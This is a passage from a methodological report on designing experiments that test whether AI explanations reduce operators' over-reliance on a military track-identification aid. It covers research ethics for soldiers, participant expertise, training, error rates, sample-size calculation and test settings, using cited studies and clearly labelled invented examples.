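| Display trial, advice only | 40% | 94% | 1.81 |
| Display trial, with explanation | 28% | 95% | 2.23 |
| Raised stakes, advice only | 26% | 78% | 1.42 |
| Raised stakes, with explanation | 18% | 80% | 1.76 |

Raising the stakes reduces over-reliance with either display, but operators also accept far fewer right labels. They are more reluctant to fire, and their d′ falls, meaning they are worse at telling right labels from wrong ones. The drop in over-reliance is therefore not a sign of more careful checking.

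Most of the explanation's benefit remains when the stakes are raised. Measured by d′, the benefit is 0.42 in the display trial and 0.34 with higher stakes. The table could also mislead readers here, because it shows the reduction in over-reliance shrinking by a third, from 12 points to eight. The reduction shrinks mainly because reluctant operators accept fewer wrong labels even without an explanation.

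Eye-tracking records would help show whether operators are checking more or have only become warier. If distress ratings and heart rates are the same in both versions, the raised stakes did not produce stress, and the experiment can't show what stress would do.

### What testers may ask of soldiers

Around 1960, US Army researchers made soldiers believe that they were about to die. Berkun, Bialek and colleagues described the experiments in *Experimental Studies of Psychological Stress in Man* (1962). In one, recruits on a military flight were told that their aircraft would have to crash-land, and then had to fill in complicated forms. In another, a soldier working alone was led to think that his wiring mistake had set off an explosion and injured someone, and he had to repair a telephone to call for help. These experiments reproduced fear, guilt and the sense that events were irreversible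 better than any method in use now, because the soldiers had not agreed to them and did not know that the emergencies were fake.

Researchers could not properly run those experiments today. With narrow exceptions, US law bars the Defense Department from funding experiments on people who have not given informed consent in advance. The American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids deceiving people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Milder deception is still possible. Holbrook and colleagues hid from participants that a robot's advice was random, but they had approval from an ethics board, obtained consent to the study and debriefed participants afterwards.

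Soldiers need extra protection because they are used to obeying orders. Under the Pentagon's instruction on human research, superiors may not influence a subordinate's decision to take part, and those in the chain of command may not attend the recruitment or consent session. If the research carries more than minimal risk and recruitment takes place in a group, the ethics board must appoint an independent person to watch over it. Researchers also can't justify a risk by pointing out that soldiers face worse in combat.

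American personnel on duty generally can't accept payment for taking part in research, except a small sum for giving blood, so large cash bonuses are mostly an option for civilians. Making operators answer to their own commander would be realistic, but it could damage their careers and pressure them to continue. The officer in the example therefore comes from another unit, and the tester should keep individual results from the operators' superiors.

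Taking measurements during stressful training that a force already runs avoids creating new danger, but students who must attend the course still need a free choice about the research. They should be able to refuse or withdraw without failing the course or having an instructor find out. The AI aid would also have to fit a decision that students already make, so a tester could not simply add one to an interrogation exercise. It might instead help students choose a route while evading capture, with an explanation such as "patrol seen on this road an hour ago".

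## Choosing operators, and using explanations in training and review

Trained operators are scarce even for tests that involve no stress, so many researchers use students or online volunteers instead. But students and operators may respond differently to the same explanation. From the words "off airline route", a student may learn that airliners keep to published routes. An operator with ten years' service already knows the routes, and the extra line may interrupt the order in which she usually checks her screens.

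### When stand-ins will do

Stand-ins are acceptable when the result depends on abilities they share with operators, such as eyesight and reading speed. The quick layout comparisons described earlier are an example. Trained operators are needed when the result depends on what they know, on habits formed with the real equipment, or on how they weigh a track against their other duties. Whether a tool will reduce over-reliance in service depends on all three, so that claim has to be tested with trained operators.

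A tester who is unsure whether students can stand in for operators can compare the two groups before adding any explanation. Suppose eight operators and 40 students classify the same 60 tracks without AI. If both groups find the same tracks hard, testing with students may be good enough for choosing between layouts. If the operators get nearly every track near an airfield right and the students get half of them wrong, an explanation of those tracks would give the students knowledge that the operators already have. Similar average scores are not enough, because the groups could be getting different tracks wrong.

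Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) studied trust in a triage aid using 263 civilians with no triage training (*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*). Civilians are easy to recruit in large numbers, but a tester would still need medics, as in the DARPA-funded triage tests, to learn how people with medical habits respond.

Some potential participants are neither novices nor serving operators. Trainees near the end of a course know the procedures but have had little time to form habits. Retired operators may remember an older display. Instructors know the job, but they explain decisions as part of their work, so they may be more patient with explanations than a crew on watch.

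### Skilled and less skilled players of Minecraft

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence that explanations can help less skilled people and hinder skilled ones. The study used Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with them. The human player built a house while a software-controlled partner fetched and crafted materials. The partner gave no explanation, a short phrase stating its current decision, or a diagram of the rules that led to the decision.

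In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each version, stopping every two minutes to answer SAGAT questions. Both the phrase and the diagram improved their comprehension of the partner's behaviour, but only the diagram helped them predict what it would do next. Neither improved their perception of the current situation, probably because everyone could already see the partner's view of the game.

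The second experiment tested whether this understanding made people faster. Thirty players aged 18 to 23, each with at least 20 hours' experience of the game, built the house alone and then once with each version of the partner. Their solo times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Novices finished significantly sooner with the phrase than with no explanation, but the diagram gave them no such benefit. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the partner's guess about what the player was doing.

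Players rated the partner with the diagram as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one that gave no explanation, although the diagram made neither group faster.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already knew well enough what a helpful partner would do, so reading about it only took up their time. Educational psychologists have found a similar pattern, called the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners slows down people who already know the material.

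These experts were young gamers, though, not professionals. The researchers decided to divide the players after noticing clusters in their solo times, although the explanations could not have affected those times. The experts' slowdown was barely statistically significant (*t* = 2.09, p of about 0.04). Above all, the researchers had tuned the partner to cooperate well, so the explanations had no bad advice to expose. An operator might accept a small delay on every track to catch one serious error, but an experiment that measures only building time can't show whether explanations would help her catch it.

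### Air traffic controllers with and without a heatmap

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) tested people whose work is much closer to air defence. Eleven experts with an average of 15 years' experience and ten students about to receive their first posting worked in a simulator at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. An algorithm proposed course changes to keep aircraft apart. The plain display showed the proposed routes and the orders to give. The display with explanations added a heatmap of the other courses the algorithm had tried, with safe ones in green and unsafe ones in red.

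The researchers measured workload as the ratio of two brain rhythms, which tends to rise with mental effort. The controllers also filled in questionnaires and gave interviews.

| Measure | Result with the heatmap | p for the heatmap | p for a different effect on experts and students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, from brain activity | Lower | 0.034 | 0.94 |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher | 0.048 | 0.43 |
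| Expected effect on own performance | No reliable difference | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Judging from these figures, the heatmap did as much for experts as for students. Yet in the interviews, students generally preferred the heatmap, while experts ended up favouring the plain display. The experts worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen, hide critical information and draw their attention away from other traffic. With only 21 people, the statistical tests could have detected only a large difference between the groups, so the results don't justify dismissing the experts' views.

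The fall in workload was also small. The display accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the index, while differences between individuals accounted for about 90%. The index may have fallen because the heatmap made proposals easier to judge, or because controllers gave them less thought. Measuring speed and accuracy would help separate these possibilities, but Cartocci and colleagues recorded neither. The heatmap also showed alternative safe courses that the plain display left out, so any benefit could have come from this extra information.

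Seven of the experts were instructors, and four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. None was a typical controller on daily shifts, and people who use the live equipment every day might find a new display more disruptive.

### How much practice, and what kind

People are slow with any new display. Suppose air-defence operators take nine seconds per track with advice only. With explanations, they take 13 seconds per track for the first 20 tracks, 10.5 for the next 20 and 9.3 from then on. A tester who measured only the first 20 tracks would report a four-second delay, nearly all of which disappears with practice.

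No fixed number of training hours suits every tool. Cartocci and colleagues gave controllers a briefing, a training session and a warm-up scenario with each display. Paleja and colleagues gave players a tutorial and the solo build, then a short video and written guide for each explanation. This much training may be enough to learn a display, but learning how an AI behaves can take longer. In the tank game that Dodge and colleagues used, two hours of practice did not make people better at predicting the AI.

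A better rule is to continue practice until performance settles. In a pilot run, operators could practise in blocks of 20 tracks until their median response time changes by less than 5% over two successive blocks. If the slowest group needs six blocks, every group in the main test should get at least six, including the group with advice only. Otherwise the explanation group would also have more experience with the aid. Practice should include wrong labels at the same rate as the test, because operators who practise only on correct labels will learn to accept everything. Operators should also learn the correct label after each track.

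Reliance may keep changing after response times have settled, because operators see few wrong labels in a session. If operators will use a tool for months, testers should test it on more than one day. *Evaluating the Effect of Time on Trust Calibration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* did so with 103 people who used an image classifier and its explanations for three days.

Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* that people playing a game with an AI partner worked with it more effectively if the researchers guided them early on in how to use its help than if they learned at their own pace. In a dissertation that also covers workload, Alami compared traditional guided training with training through real-time explanations. The explanations could be as effective as the guided training, both for improving performance and for matching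 people's trust to what the AI deserved.

If that holds for air-defence crews, units could save instructors' time. But the dissertation's summary gives no sample size or margin of error, so one method may still be better than the other. To show that they are equally good, researchers need to decide in advance how small a difference counts as equal. The same applies to showing that a result carries over to a shorter deadline.

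Learning from explanations can also raise confidence without raising skill. *Developing an explainable artificial intelligence tool for training novices*, a University of Queensland project with 219 novices, compared four types of explanation with a control without one. Accuracy and speed did not differ significantly between conditions, and participants grew more confident while their accuracy stayed low. The source is a project page, so it deserves little weight by itself, but it is a reason to test trainees' decisions as well as ask whether they feel ready.

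### Keeping explanations for before and after the mission

If explanations take too much attention in combat, operators could study them beforehand, fight with the plain display and review them afterwards. The controllers in Toulouse thought the heatmap more useful for training and planning than for live traffic, and the US Army laboratory advised keeping transparency out of the busiest phases of flight.

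The proposal can work only for errors that follow a pattern. Crews might learn in training that the aid often labels returning friendly jets as hostile when their transponders fail, and remember this during a raid without needing text on the screen. But they can't learn in advance when the radar will swap the data of two particular aircraft.

The pattern of errors that crews learn in training must also last. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that people will struggle to keep an accurate picture of an AI system that keeps learning and changing, and that training time may be limited. A crew might keep rejecting "hostile" labels near the patrol route after a software update has fixed the fault that made them unreliable. The training that had reduced the crew's over-reliance on the system would then lead them to rely on it too little.

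Trainees may also come to depend on the explanations. Psychologists who study skill learning have found that constant guidance can improve performance during practice but weaken it once the guidance stops. Some controllers worried that students who rely on the AI early in training will adopt its way of solving conflicts before developing their own.

### After-action review for AI

The US Army devised the after-action review in the 1970s as a structured discussion of what a unit meant to do, what happened and why. *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of 61 studies in which such reviews had useful effects. Khanna's team at Oregon State University adapted the method to examine an AI's decisions instead of a soldier's.

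In the team's version, a facilitator first describes the task and the AI's objective. For each decision, the facilitator and the person assessing the AI then work through what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what to learn from it. At the end, the assessor draws general lessons from all the decisions. In early trials, people told Dodge, Khanna and colleagues that the procedure helped them organise their thoughts.

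For the controlled experiment mentioned earlier, the team recruited people who knew strategy games but had no background in AI. Participants watched a replay of two AI players fighting each other and looked for flaws in one player's reasoning. All of them could open a diagram of the moves the AI had considered and the results it expected, but only half the experiment's conditions included the review procedure. People who followed the procedure did better on all ten known flaws and were, on average, almost six times as likely to find a given flaw.

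Everyone had the explanations, so the result is evidence for the procedure, not for the explanations. The procedure probably worked partly because people had to predict the AI's move before seeing it, which made them think about what a good move would be, but Dodge and colleagues did not test that step separately. The participants also had no raid to fight while they reviewed the game, and nobody tested whether finding flaws in a replay helped them reject bad advice later.

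An air-defence unit could try the method with little change. The operator watches a recorded track and classifies it, then sees the aid's label and what the aircraft turned out to be. She reads the aid's reasons only after that, and looks for any mistake. The review should include tracks the aid labelled correctly, or the crew may learn only to distrust it. The aid must also save its reasons when it labels each track, because reasons that a language model writes the next day may have played no part in the label.

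### A test of explanations used only in training

To test this proposal, the tester must take the explanations away. Suppose four groups of operators train for the same number of hours on the same kinds of track, and all learn the correct label after each one. They then face new tracks under the high radio load from the earlier example, once the next day and again after 30 days or the usual gap between training and duty. Some of the aid's wrong labels come from a recurring fault that appeared in training, and others from one-off faults.

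The table gives invented results. Under-reliance is the same in every group.

| Group | Recurring fault: wrong labels accepted next day | Recurring fault: after 30 days | One-off faults: next day | Radio calls missed next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only throughout | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Explanations in training only | 38% | 46% | 50% | 10% |
| Explanations in training only, with structured reviews | 34% | 37% | 50% | 10% |
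| Explanations in training and in the test | 36% | 37% | 48% | 22% |

Training with explanations reduces over-reliance when the recurring fault occurs by 12 percentage points the next day, but by only four after a month. Without the retest, a tester would have recommended a course whose effect soon fades. Structured reviews reduce over-reliance by 16 points at first and 13 after a month. At that point, operators trained with these reviews do as well on the recurring fault as the group that still has explanations on the screen. They also miss far fewer radio calls than that group on the first test. No form of training helps with the one-off faults, so the unit would need another safeguard against them.

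Another group should hold the same reviews without seeing the aid's reasons. If it does equally well, the improvement comes from the discussion, and the unit doesn't need the explanation tool.

The tester shouldn't reveal the right answers after the first test, because that would give operators extra training. Taking the first test may also refresh their memories, so some should take only the second if there are enough operators. The tester should also record how often operators used the aid between tests. A harder version would update the aid to remove the recurring fault before the retest, then check whether operators start accepting the labels they had learned to reject.

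### Recruiting, mixing and reporting

Recruitment has to start early. Cartocci and colleagues found that recruiting controllers took long coordination with their managers, and kept each session under an hour and a half. A tester can also take a portable simulator to the unit and use scheduled training days, with the safeguards for free consent described earlier. Stand-ins can find unclear instructions and software faults before the operators take part.

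When a test includes both stand-ins and operators, the tester should report their results separately and decide beforehand that the operators' results determine the conclusion about service. Suppose an explanation reduces over-reliance by 14 percentage points among 30 students and by two points among ten operators. The average for all 40 people is 11 points, which would pass the ten-point standard in the air-defence example even though the explanation barely helps the operators.

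Years of service are a poor measure of experience on their own. An operator may have spent most of them on a different radar, or at a desk. Testers should define their experience groups before the main test and report, for each group:

- current role, and hours on this equipment
- time since the last live or simulated watch
- previous use of this aid or a similar one
- score on a common set of tracks without AI
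- how many people the tester invited, how many took part and how many dropped out

The unaided score is the most useful of these, because the tester can plot each operator's benefit from the explanation against it. If the benefit shrinks steadily as unaided skill rises, a unit can test its own crews unaided on the same tracks and estimate from their scores how much the explanation would help them.

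## Setting how often the AI errs, and how many trials that takes

Testers can't measure over-reliance unless the aid gives operators some wrong advice, so they have to decide how often it errs. If the track-identification aid is wrong on 2% of tracks, an operator who classifies 60 tracks in half an hour will see about one wrong label, which is too few to estimate how often she accepts them. At an error rate of 20% she will see 12. But an operator who meets a mistake every two or three minutes may watch the aid more closely than one who hasn't seen a mistake all day, and the unit needs to know how operators behave when mistakes are rare.

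Most researchers make the AI err often. It was wrong on 30% of the loan applications and about half of the hotel reviews in the experiments described earlier. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), the AI was right about 60% of the time, no more often than people working alone. Errors are also frequent in experiments with military tasks. The mine-detection aid in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* was right on 83% of trials, and half of all trials contained a mine.

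The AI's accuracy can affect results more than the explanation does. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), the AI's accuracy varied randomly between participants and accounted for 28% of the variation in their accuracy, while explanations made no significant difference. An aid can also be too inaccurate to be worth explaining. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites evidence that people may do worse with an aid than without one if it is right less than about 70–75% of the time.

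An aid that rarely errs overall can still be wrong most of the times it labels a track hostile. Suppose it correctly labels 98% of hostile tracks and 98% of the others. If half of all tracks are hostile, 98% of its "hostile" labels are right. If only one track in 100 is hostile, then out of 10,000 tracks it correctly labels 98 as hostile and mislabels 198 others as hostile. About two-thirds of its "hostile" labels are then wrong, although it still errs on only 2% of tracks. The tester therefore needs a realistic share of hostile tracks as well as a realistic error rate.

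### Rare targets and first failures

Psychologists have studied rare events mostly through visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which even trained radiologists and airport screeners were susceptible to this effect.

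Wolfe's team later tried seven remedies. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. A test with many wrong labels and feedback after each track resembles that remedy, so it may make operators more vigilant than they would be in service.

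High stakes may not cancel the effect of rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but how often a target appeared mattered more than its reward. Adding a second person may not help much either. In one study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of cases, and combining more people's judgements did not reduce the misses.

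These people were searching for a rare object, which may differ from noticing a rare piece of bad advice, as an operator with a reliable aid must do. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to drifting attention, which seems more likely on a quiet watch than in a raid.

Research on automation is more relevant to busy operators. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that people were much worse at detecting automation failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes, and only when people had other tasks, so a ten-minute test with a single task would miss it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* adds that people are more likely to become complacent about a reliable aid when nobody explains its behaviour, which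 is a reason to expect explanations to help.

People also miss surprising events more often. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) pooled 26 flight-simulation studies in which something rare happened without warning, such as an aircraft appearing on the runway. Pilots missed 48% of the first such events they met and 29% of later ones. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) examined events outside the cockpit window in an overlapping set of studies. Pilots missed 50% of the truly surprising events and 23% of the merely unexpected ones.

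However, an AI's label appears on a screen, and Hooey and colleagues found no such difference for events inside the cockpit, where pilots missed 41% of both first and later events. The researchers suggest that pilots already expect instrument faults. Operators who know their aid makes mistakes may likewise be less surprised by the first one. Pilots in these studies also only had to notice a plainly visible event, whereas an operator has to work out that a label is wrong.

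Hooey and colleagues also found that a helpful display can make pilots more likely to miss other things. Pilots missed 45% of unexpected events outside the window when they had a "highway in the sky", which draws the planned flight path as a track through the air, and 22% without it. A panel showing the AI's reasons could draw an operator's attention away in the same way. The tester can check for this by adding an unexpected event that the panel doesn't cover, such as an aircraft that appears on the radar picture without a label.

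### Reweighting the results for a better aid

In the earlier 200-track example, the groups with and without explanations were equally accurate because the aid was wrong on 20% of tracks. If the aid were wrong on 2%, and operators accepted the same shares of right and wrong labels as before, the results for 1,000 tracks would be as follows.

| Per 1,000 tracks | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
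|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | 12 | 14 |
| Right labels rejected (of 980) | 61 | 37 |
| All wrong decisions | 73 | 51 |

At the 2% error rate, the explanation prevents 22 wrong decisions per 1,000 tracks, although it makes operators accept more wrong labels. It does more harm than good only if accepting a wrong label is more than about 12 times as bad as rejecting a right one, whereas at the 20% error rate it did so if accepting a wrong label was even slightly worse. A tester who reported the laboratory result without reweighting it could therefore reject a tool that would help the unit.

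### Why acceptance rates may not stay the same

The reweighting assumes that operators accept the same share of wrong labels however often the AI errs. Signal detection theory gives a reason to doubt this. If the AI's error rate were 2%, an operator with the advice-only group's sensitivity who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would accept about 99% of wrong labels, because so few of the labels she doubted would be wrong. Even if she thought accepting a wrong label was five times as bad as rejecting a right one, she would accept 87% of wrong labels, compared with the 60% assumed in the table.

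Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption directly in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. They gave 193 students and other volunteers the uninhabited-vehicle task, with an aid that gave correct advice on either 65% or 90% of 120 missions. One display showed the aid's final scores for each vehicle, and a fuller one also showed how the aid had calculated them.

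With the fuller display, people rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid but only 65% from the more reliable one. With the simpler display, reliability made no clear difference, and people rejected 67% of the more reliable aid's wrong recommendations. So when mistakes were less common, the fuller display was no better than the simpler one at helping people catch them. It did stop people from underusing the less reliable aid's good advice, a problem that hardly arose with the more reliable aid. Testing only the less reliable aid would therefore have overstated both benefits of the fuller display.

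The evidence is only suggestive. The interaction between display and reliability was not significant for rejecting wrong advice (p = 0.12), and an earlier experiment that Gegoff and colleagues cite, with reliabilities of 70% and 90%, found no interaction on any measure. At 90% reliability, each person saw at most 12 wrong recommendations. The researchers also told participants in general terms how reliable the aid was, so the change could have come from the description as much as from experience. Even an aid that errs on 10% of missions errs five times as often as the one in the table.

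A small shift in acceptance can reverse a conclusion. If operators at the 2% error rate accepted 80% of wrong labels with advice only and 75% with explanations, the counts would be 16 and 15 instead of 12 and 14. A tester who has to use frequent errors should therefore run at least two rates, such as 20% and 5%. If acceptance of wrong labels differs between the two rates, the tester can't safely use either figure to predict behaviour at 2%.

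### How many wrong labels, and how many operators

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the over-reliance rates in two groups and *p̄* their average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of wrong labels that each group must encounter is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose the tester wants to detect a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 40%. The formula gives 97 encounters in each condition.

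It treats every encounter as independent, which is true only if each comes from a different operator. Someone who accepts one wrong label is likelier than her colleagues to accept the next. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this. It is 0 if an operator's decisions resemble each other no more than those of different people, and 1 if every operator accepts either all wrong labels or none. With *m* encounters per operator, the tester multiplies *n* by

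1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With four encounters per operator and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6. The 97 encounters increase to about 155, which requires 39 operators per condition. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of encounters.

| Wrong labels per operator | Operators per condition | Tracks each, if 20% are wrong | Tracks each, if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 5 | 50 |
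| 4 | 39 | 20 | 200 |
| 10 | 28 | 50 | 500 |
| 20 | 24 | 100 | 1,000 |

At two tracks a minute, 200 tracks take an hour and 40 minutes, which is feasible, but a thousand take more than eight hours. Longer sessions also bring diminishing returns, because with this correlation the study needs at least 20 operators per condition, however many tracks it uses.

A fall of 20 points is a large effect. The standard set earlier for the air-defence test was a fall of ten points, from 40% to 30%. Detecting a fall of that size takes 356 encounters per condition, or 143 operators with four wrong labels each. Few forces could spare 286 trained operators to compare two displays, so a tester with fewer should state before the experiment the smallest effect it could detect.

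Small tests can also seem more reassuring than they are. Suppose 24 operators each see one surprise error and none accepts it. If the true acceptance rate were 12%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.88^24 ≈ 0.05), so the 95% upper bound on the acceptance rate is about 12%. To bring the bound below 2%, the tester would need 149 operators with no acceptances.

### Getting more from few operators

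In a crossover design, each operator works with both displays. With four wrong labels under each display and the same correlation, a crossover study could detect the fall from 60% to 40% with about 20 operators in total, instead of 78 in two separate groups. This assumes that the explanation helps everyone about equally and that operators carry nothing over from one display to the other. The second assumption can't hold when the study tests how operators respond to the aid's first failure, because each operator can experience that only once.

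Tracks differ as well as people. If every operator sees the same four wrong labels and one has an unusually revealing explanation, the tester may mistake a fact about that track for a fact about the display. It is better to prepare 20 or 30 wrong labels and give each operator a different selection. A mixed-effects model can then allow for both kinds of variation:

log-odds of accepting a wrong label = *a* + *b* × (1 if the explanation is shown, otherwise 0) + operator effect + track effect

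Here *b* is the average effect of the explanation. The model estimates how much operators and tracks vary and widens the margin of error around *b* to match. It uses the data well but can't make up for missing encounters.

Bayesian pooling combines new results with evidence from earlier experiments. Suppose students accepted 40% of wrong labels, and the tester gives this evidence the weight of ten observations of operators, equivalent to four acceptances in ten. If none of 24 operators then accepts a wrong label, the combined estimate is four in 34, or 12%, with a 95% upper bound of about 22%. This is more cautious than an estimate from the operators' data alone, but it depends on the weight of ten, which is a judgement. The tester should fix the weight in advance and publish the result with and without the student data.

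To study a first failure, the tester can run a long session in which the aid makes no mistakes until it gives one plausible wrong label at the end. Operators should have other work during the session, since people in the 1993 study detected failures efficiently when monitoring was their only task. Each operator provides only one observation, so the comparison again needs 97 operators per condition. The tester should see everyone from one unit within a day or two, before word of the final track spreads.

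After the surprise failure, the same session can continue with a block of tracks on which the aid is often wrong. The surprise shows how operators respond to an unexpected failure, and the later block provides enough errors to compare the displays more precisely. The surprise has to come first because an operator who has just seen ten wrong labels will expect more.

### Which errors to include

The kind of error can matter as much as the number. Five kinds are worth considering for the air-defence test.

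| Error | Instance | Question for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible mistake | The aid labels a friendly jet with a broken transponder hostile | Do the reasons help operators notice the mistake? |
| Wrong label with persuasive reasons | The radar has swapped the data of two aircraft, so the reasons look sound | Do the reasons make operators accept more wrong labels? |
| Right label with a wrong reason | The aid correctly labels a drone hostile but reports it as off an airline route when it is on one | Do operators reject good advice? |
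| Enemy deception | A hostile drone follows an airline route and copies an airliner's transponder code | Do operators accept reasons that the enemy has arranged? |
| Unfamiliar conditions | The aid has no training data on a new type of aircraft | Do operators notice that the aid is guessing? |

If the AI's mistakes look absurd, almost any display will seem effective. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. Sometimes its work failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that caused no obvious failure. People who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some made only general checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. An operator can misread "no transponder reply" in the same way, by taking it as proof of hostile intent when the transponder is broken.

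Real aids also tend to fail on hard cases. In one of their ship-collision experiments, Pharmer and colleagues made the aid err more often as the problems became harder, and testers could do the same with radar tracks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two studies in which people thought an AI was less accurate if its mistakes were on easy tasks. One mistake on an easy track early in a session might therefore make operators doubt the aid on every later track.

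A test of persuasive explanations needs to count how often people override wrong recommendations, separately from their overall accuracy. Preliminary results in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) suggest that people overrode fewer wrong recommendations when the AI also showed the outcomes it predicted. With those outcomes shown, they overrode only 29.1% of the wrong recommendations, but their overall accuracy was about 66% either way.

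Few tests include correct advice given for a wrong reason, but the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues did. On some missions the aid miscalculated a factor and still recommended the better vehicle. Participants chose a vehicle and reported whether the aid's information was accurate, and accepting the advice counted as correct only if both answers were right. An air-defence operator may not have time for a second answer on every track, so the tester could ask for it on a few tracks chosen at random. It is useful for the operator to notice a false reason, but rejecting a correct label because of it would let the drone through.

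Enemy deception differs from an ordinary fault because the reasons the aid gives may all be true. An enemy drone can actually fly an airline route and send a valid reply. Whoever designs these tracks should know which reasons the aid displays, since an enemy who had captured or studied an aid would know what to imitate.

Unfamiliar conditions can produce many errors at once. Suppose the aid is wrong on 20 of 1,000 tracks, and 15 of those errors fall among 30 tracks that arrive while the enemy is jamming the radar. The aid is wrong half the time during the jamming and about 0.5% of the time otherwise. Spreading the 20 errors evenly would give the same overall error rate but would not test whether operators notice the rise in errors and stop relying on the aid.

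Operators need to encounter each kind of error often enough to support a separate conclusion about it. If detecting an effect on plausible mistakes takes 97 encounters, a test of deception takes another 97. With few operators, it is better to choose one or two kinds for the main comparison and treat the others as exploratory.

### When operators learn of mistakes late, or never

Participants in the vehicle experiment learned after every mission whether the aid had been right. An air-defence operator may learn within minutes that she has fired on a friendly aircraft, but may never learn that a drone she let pass was scouting her position. She may also have several aids and not know which one caused a bad result.

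In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this last problem in a naval battle game. Each of 26 video-game players had five aircraft to divide between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Every minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend and another recommended how many should attack. Players had 30 seconds to decide. They could see a running score, but all their decisions affected the final result, which they learned only at the end of the game.

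Players tended to score higher if they launched their defenders late and gradually, but the defence adviser favoured launching them immediately and together. Attack timing affected scores less. Yet players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a bad game, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. They changed attack timing much less after a good game (p = 0.002 for the interaction). Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions, and the wrong adviser, for their losses.

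The evidence that players changed how they played is stronger than the evidence about what they blamed. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from players' moves and did not analyse the questionnaires in which players had reported each adviser's mistakes. They also judged which strategy was best from the scores in these games, not from a proof. No group received immediate feedback on each decision, so the experiment can't show that delayed feedback caused the misdirected changes. Half the players also saw how confident each adviser was, but the researchers report no result for that comparison, so we don't know whether it helped players find the source of a mistake.

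A tester could test this with two aids in the air-defence simulator, one that labels tracks and one that recommends which launcher to use. After a missile misses because of a poor launcher recommendation, operators should become more careful with that aid but accept track labels as readily as before. If explanations help operators identify which aid caused the miss, the group that sees explanations should make this distinction more often.

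Without feedback, an operator can also misjudge how reliable a single aid is. In the reweighted example, an operator with advice only rejects 69 labels in 1,000 tracks, of which eight are wrong and 61 are right. If she never learns which labels were wrong and trusts her own judgement, she will think the aid errs on about 7% of tracks, when the true figure is 2%. With explanations, she rejects 43 labels and will estimate about 4%. At the 20% error rate, she would instead underestimate how often the aid errs, because she rejects only 13% of labels with advice only and 9% with explanations.

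The main test should therefore give operators the feedback they would get in service, with the same gaps and delays. If the unit could provide more, for example by reviewing radar recordings every evening, the tester can add a group that receives it. At the end of the test, the tester can take a minute to ask operators how many of the aid's labels were wrong. Comparing their answers with the true number shows whether the feedback gave them a realistic idea of the aid's reliability.

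## Moving from simulators to exercises and service use

The tracks must be simulated for a tester to decide how often the aid errs and when operators learn of its mistakes. In a live exercise, many of the conditions depend on real aircraft and weather, and in service they also depend on the enemy. But operators in a simulator know that nothing is flying towards them, and the simulator's designers may have left out something that matters. By running tests in sequence, a tester can study each question in the cheapest suitable setting, then check whether the answer holds in a more realistic one.

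### Five settings

| Setting | What it adds | What control the tester gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop task: people accept or reject labels on an ordinary computer | Many participants and many wrong labels | Almost none |
| Part-task simulator: one operator with the real display, moving tracks and a radio | Habits formed on the equipment, and competing work | The time spent on each track |
| Full crew simulator: everyone in the post, including the commander | Conversation, orders and second opinions | Separate results for each operator, because crew members influence each other |
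| Live exercise: real radar, aircraft and weather | Fatigue, and faults that nobody thought to simulate | The number of wrong labels, and the chance to repeat a track exactly |
| Monitored use in service | A real enemy, real consequences and months of habit | Nearly everything, often including knowledge of what a track was |

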